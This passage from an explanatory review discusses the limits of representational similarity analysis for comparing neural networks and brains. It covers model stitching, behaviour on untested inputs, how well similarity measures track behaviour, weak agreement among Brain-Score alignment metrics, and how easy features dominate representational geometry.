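Harvey and colleagues' result concerns the best possible readouts rather than the ones a system has. Braun and colleagues point out that the second layer of the two-layer network can change while the first stays the same. One version of the network might use geometry A only to separate ab from cd, and another only to tell a from b. The two versions would have identical hidden RDMs even though they perform different tasks.

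An average over random targets also includes many that would be useless to any animal or network. Harvey and colleagues suggest that researchers could instead choose a few targets in advance, which would suit a hypothesis about what a brain area is for. They also give formulas for the targets on which two systems agree most and least.

With artificial networks, researchers can test later stages more directly by *stitching*. They run the first layers of one network, convert the result with a small fitted mapping, and pass it to the later layers of another. If the second network still performs well, the first one's representation contains the information those later layers need. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* shows that the test has to succeed in both directions. Any layer can be stitched into the next layer of its own network, because the network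 already contains the mapping, but stitching in the reverse direction may be impossible if the later layer has discarded information.

The outcome of stitching, like that of linear probing, also depends on how flexible the mapping is. Two representations may look different when only rotations are allowed but equivalent when the mapping can be nonlinear.

### Behaviour on new inputs

An RDM covers only the items that researchers tested. Suppose every picture in a set has a black border whose pixels have the value 0. A weight from a border pixel is then multiplied by zero, so it can take any value without changing any activation or distance. Two networks with identical RDMs could therefore respond quite differently to a picture with a bright border.

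Braun and colleagues made a similar change to a nonlinear digit classifier. They altered its weights only along input directions that the training pictures never used, so its responses to those pictures stayed the same. When they added noise to the inputs, the altered networks made more errors than the originals. Networks altered in other ways that preserve the function, such as duplicating units, did not make more errors.

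The blurred digits in Bertram and colleagues' experiment give weaker evidence of the same kind. The specialised networks were 3.6 percentage points less accurate on average over the three heaviest levels of blur, a statistically significant difference. But the difference wasn't significant at any single level. They were slightly more accurate at the mildest level tested, and slightly less accurate on clear pictures. So the RSA score didn't reflect a difference in robustness, but that difference was probably small.

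More varied items reduce this uncertainty, as they did in the experiments with planted pixels, but any set of photographs will leave some directions untested.

### Which scores track behaviour

In practice, networks with similar geometries might still tend to behave alike. In *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, Bo and colleagues tested this with 19 vision models, eight similarity measures and 20 sets of pictures, ranging from altered ImageNet photographs to faces and flowers. For each model, they usually trained a linear classifier on activations from the next-to-last layer. They then compared the classifiers' answers in several ways, such as which pictures they got wrong and which categories they confused.

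This produced two similarity tables for the models, one based on their representations and one on their behaviour. The correlation between the tables depended heavily on the measure:

| Measure | Average correlation with behavioural similarity |
|---|---|
| Procrustes distance | 0.70 |
| Linear CKA | 0.66 |
| RSA | 0.53 |
| Linear predictivity | 0.30 |
| CCA | 0.22 |

Linear predictivity measures how well a fitted linear mapping predicts one network's activations from another's. Like CCA, it largely ignores the relative sizes of distances. The measures that account for them performed better, which supports comparing geometries.

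Two features of the design probably raised the correlations. First, the models included untrained versions of four networks, which behave unlike trained ones. Procrustes distance was best at separating trained from untrained models, while CCA and linear predictivity were poor at it, so some of the ranking in the table may reflect this one coarse distinction. Second, the behaviour came from linear classifiers that the researchers had fitted to the same layers, and Harvey and colleagues' result implies that CKA measures something close to the output of such classifiers. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that a different readout, such as one that uses only a few units, could change the results.

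A harder test would use networks that differ less. *From Layers to Networks* (2026) describes a benchmark, *ReSi*, that compares networks with the same architecture and training data but different random seeds. It tests whether the pairs with less similar representations also differ more in accuracy and in their predictions.

*Measuring the Measures* (2025) tested how well similarity scores separate families of models and found that RSA did so particularly well, even separating supervised from unsupervised versions of the same architecture. But Bo and colleagues found that architecture had little effect on behaviour, so a measure that identifies a model's family well doesn't necessarily predict what the model does. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025), from the same research group as Bo and colleagues, argues that each measure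 captures a different kind of correspondence and that their results often conflict.

One inference from behaviour to representation is fairly safe. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, points out that if two networks give different outputs, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification step accounts for the whole difference. The networks may still score as highly similar at one layer and diverge later.

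### Weak agreement among alignment scores

The scores used to call a model human-like or brain-like also often rank models differently. *How Aligned are Different Alignment Metrics?* (Ahlert, Klein and colleagues, 2024) analysed results from Brain-Score, a public benchmark that compares vision models with primate brain recordings and behaviour. Across 80 models and 69 scores, the average rank correlation between two scores was only 0.198, and some correlations were negative. The two models with the best overall results ranked 71st and 75th on the brain recordings.

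Ahlert and colleagues added the odd-one-out score that Muttenthaler and colleagues had used. It correlated more strongly with scores for V1, an early visual area, than with other behavioural scores or scores for inferior temporal cortex, even though the geometry of inferior temporal cortex resembles human similarity judgments.

That result is a reason for caution, but it is tentative. It rests on 42 models, including 13 variants of one network, MobileNetV2, and most of the correlations were not statistically significant. Comparing similar models also tends to lower correlations, because small differences between them are hard to measure reliably.

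Scores can agree weakly without being faulty. A score for V1 and a score for naming objects measure different things, so a model can do well on one and poorly on the other. Ahlert and colleagues conclude that alignment with human perception has several dimensions. If so, averaging the scores into a single ranking hides the differences researchers would most want to know about.

### Features that take up little of the geometry

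A feature can strongly affect a network's output but barely affect its RDM. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to answer two unrelated questions about a list of 32 ones and zeros. The easy question was whether one particular entry was a 1, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other entries was odd. The networks learned to answer both perfectly, even for lists they had not seen.

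In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) measured how much of the variation in the next-to-last layer each feature explained. The easy feature explained over 50% and the hard one only about 5%. Yet the last layer computes the answer for each feature in the same way, as a weighted sum of the same units.

We can estimate how this affects an RDM by assuming a total variance of 1, of which the easy feature accounts for 0.5, the hard feature for 0.05 and unrelated variation for 0.45. We also assume that each feature is present in half the lists.

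| Two lists differ in | Average squared distance |
|---|---|
| Neither feature | 0.9 |
| The hard feature only | 1.1 |
| The easy feature only | 2.9 |
| Both features | 3.1 |

A difference in the easy feature adds 2 to the squared distance, while a difference in the hard one adds 0.2. A correlation depends on how much the RDM's cells vary, and each feature's contribution to that variation is proportional to the square of the amount it adds. The hard feature therefore accounts for a tenth as much of the activity as the easy one, but only a hundredth as much of the variation between cells. If we ignore the unrelated variation, this RDM would correlate at 0.995 with the RDM of a network that represented only the easy feature, and at 0.10 with the RDM of one that represented only the hard feature.

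The networks' actual RDMs followed this pattern. Networks trained on both questions had RDMs very similar to those of networks trained only on the easy question and very different from those of networks trained only on the hard one. In another comparison, the RDMs of networks trained on several hard questions were less similar to each other than to those of networks trained on easy questions about the same entries. Using cosine distance instead of Euclidean distance gave similar results.

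### Why easy features dominate

Part of the reason is that networks learn the easy feature first, and its representation keeps growing while they learn the hard one. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap between the two but didn't close it.

A network can also compute a hard feature in more ways than an easy one. To solve XOR, for example, it can compute "X or Y, but not both", or it can compute "X without Y" and "Y without X" and then combine them. Both methods give the same answer but produce different intermediate patterns. The gap disappeared when the researchers trained the network on the hard question first and counted all patterns related to that question.

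Frequency in the training data also mattered, as features present in only 10% of the examples took up less of the variance than equally difficult ones present in half. Harder features were sometimes represented more strongly than easier ones. For example, residual networks, a common type of image network with connections that skip layers, represented shape more strongly than colour in pictures of single objects, although colour was easier to learn. Researchers therefore can't correct an RDM simply by assuming that it gives easy features too much weight.

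The easy feature really does dominate the representation and affects later learning, so one could argue that none of this is a bias. When Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on these representations, with both features highly predictive of the label, the classifiers relied more on the easy one. An RDM is therefore informative about what a new readout would tend to pick up, but much less so about everything the existing network computes.

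### Interpreting a network with RSA

A high RSA score may mean only that two systems share their most prominent features. A low score is also ambiguous, because two networks can compute the same hard feature through different intermediate patterns.

This also makes the noise ceiling harder to interpret. If people or animals compute something important in different ways, that part of their geometry lowers the ceiling just as noise does. In Lampinen and colleagues' comparison, a network trained on easy questions could reach a ceiling estimated from networks trained on hard ones, even though it could not answer any of the hard questions.

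If researchers know the dominant feature, they can hold it constant. Comparing only lists with the same answer to the easy question removes that feature's effect on the distances, much as comparing pictures within a category removes the effect of categories. Weighting all directions of activity equally instead would work poorly, because most of them are noise. In the network with two questions, only two directions affect the output.

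Changing a representation gives stronger evidence of how a system works than measuring it does. Lampinen and colleagues calculated the average difference between the network's patterns for the two answers to the hard question, then added it to the representation or subtracted it. This reversed the network's answers to the hard question without affecting its answers to the easy one, even though the hard question's feature accounted for little of the variance.

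Such tests work only on features that someone has thought to look for. If researchers find their candidates with methods that favour high-variance features, they may confirm that each candidate matters and still miss others. Lampinen and colleagues recommend first describing the system's behaviour as completely as possible. In their simple networks, this would reveal the missing feature, because the easy feature can't account for correct answers to the hard question. A brain has far more outputs, and nobody has a full list of them.
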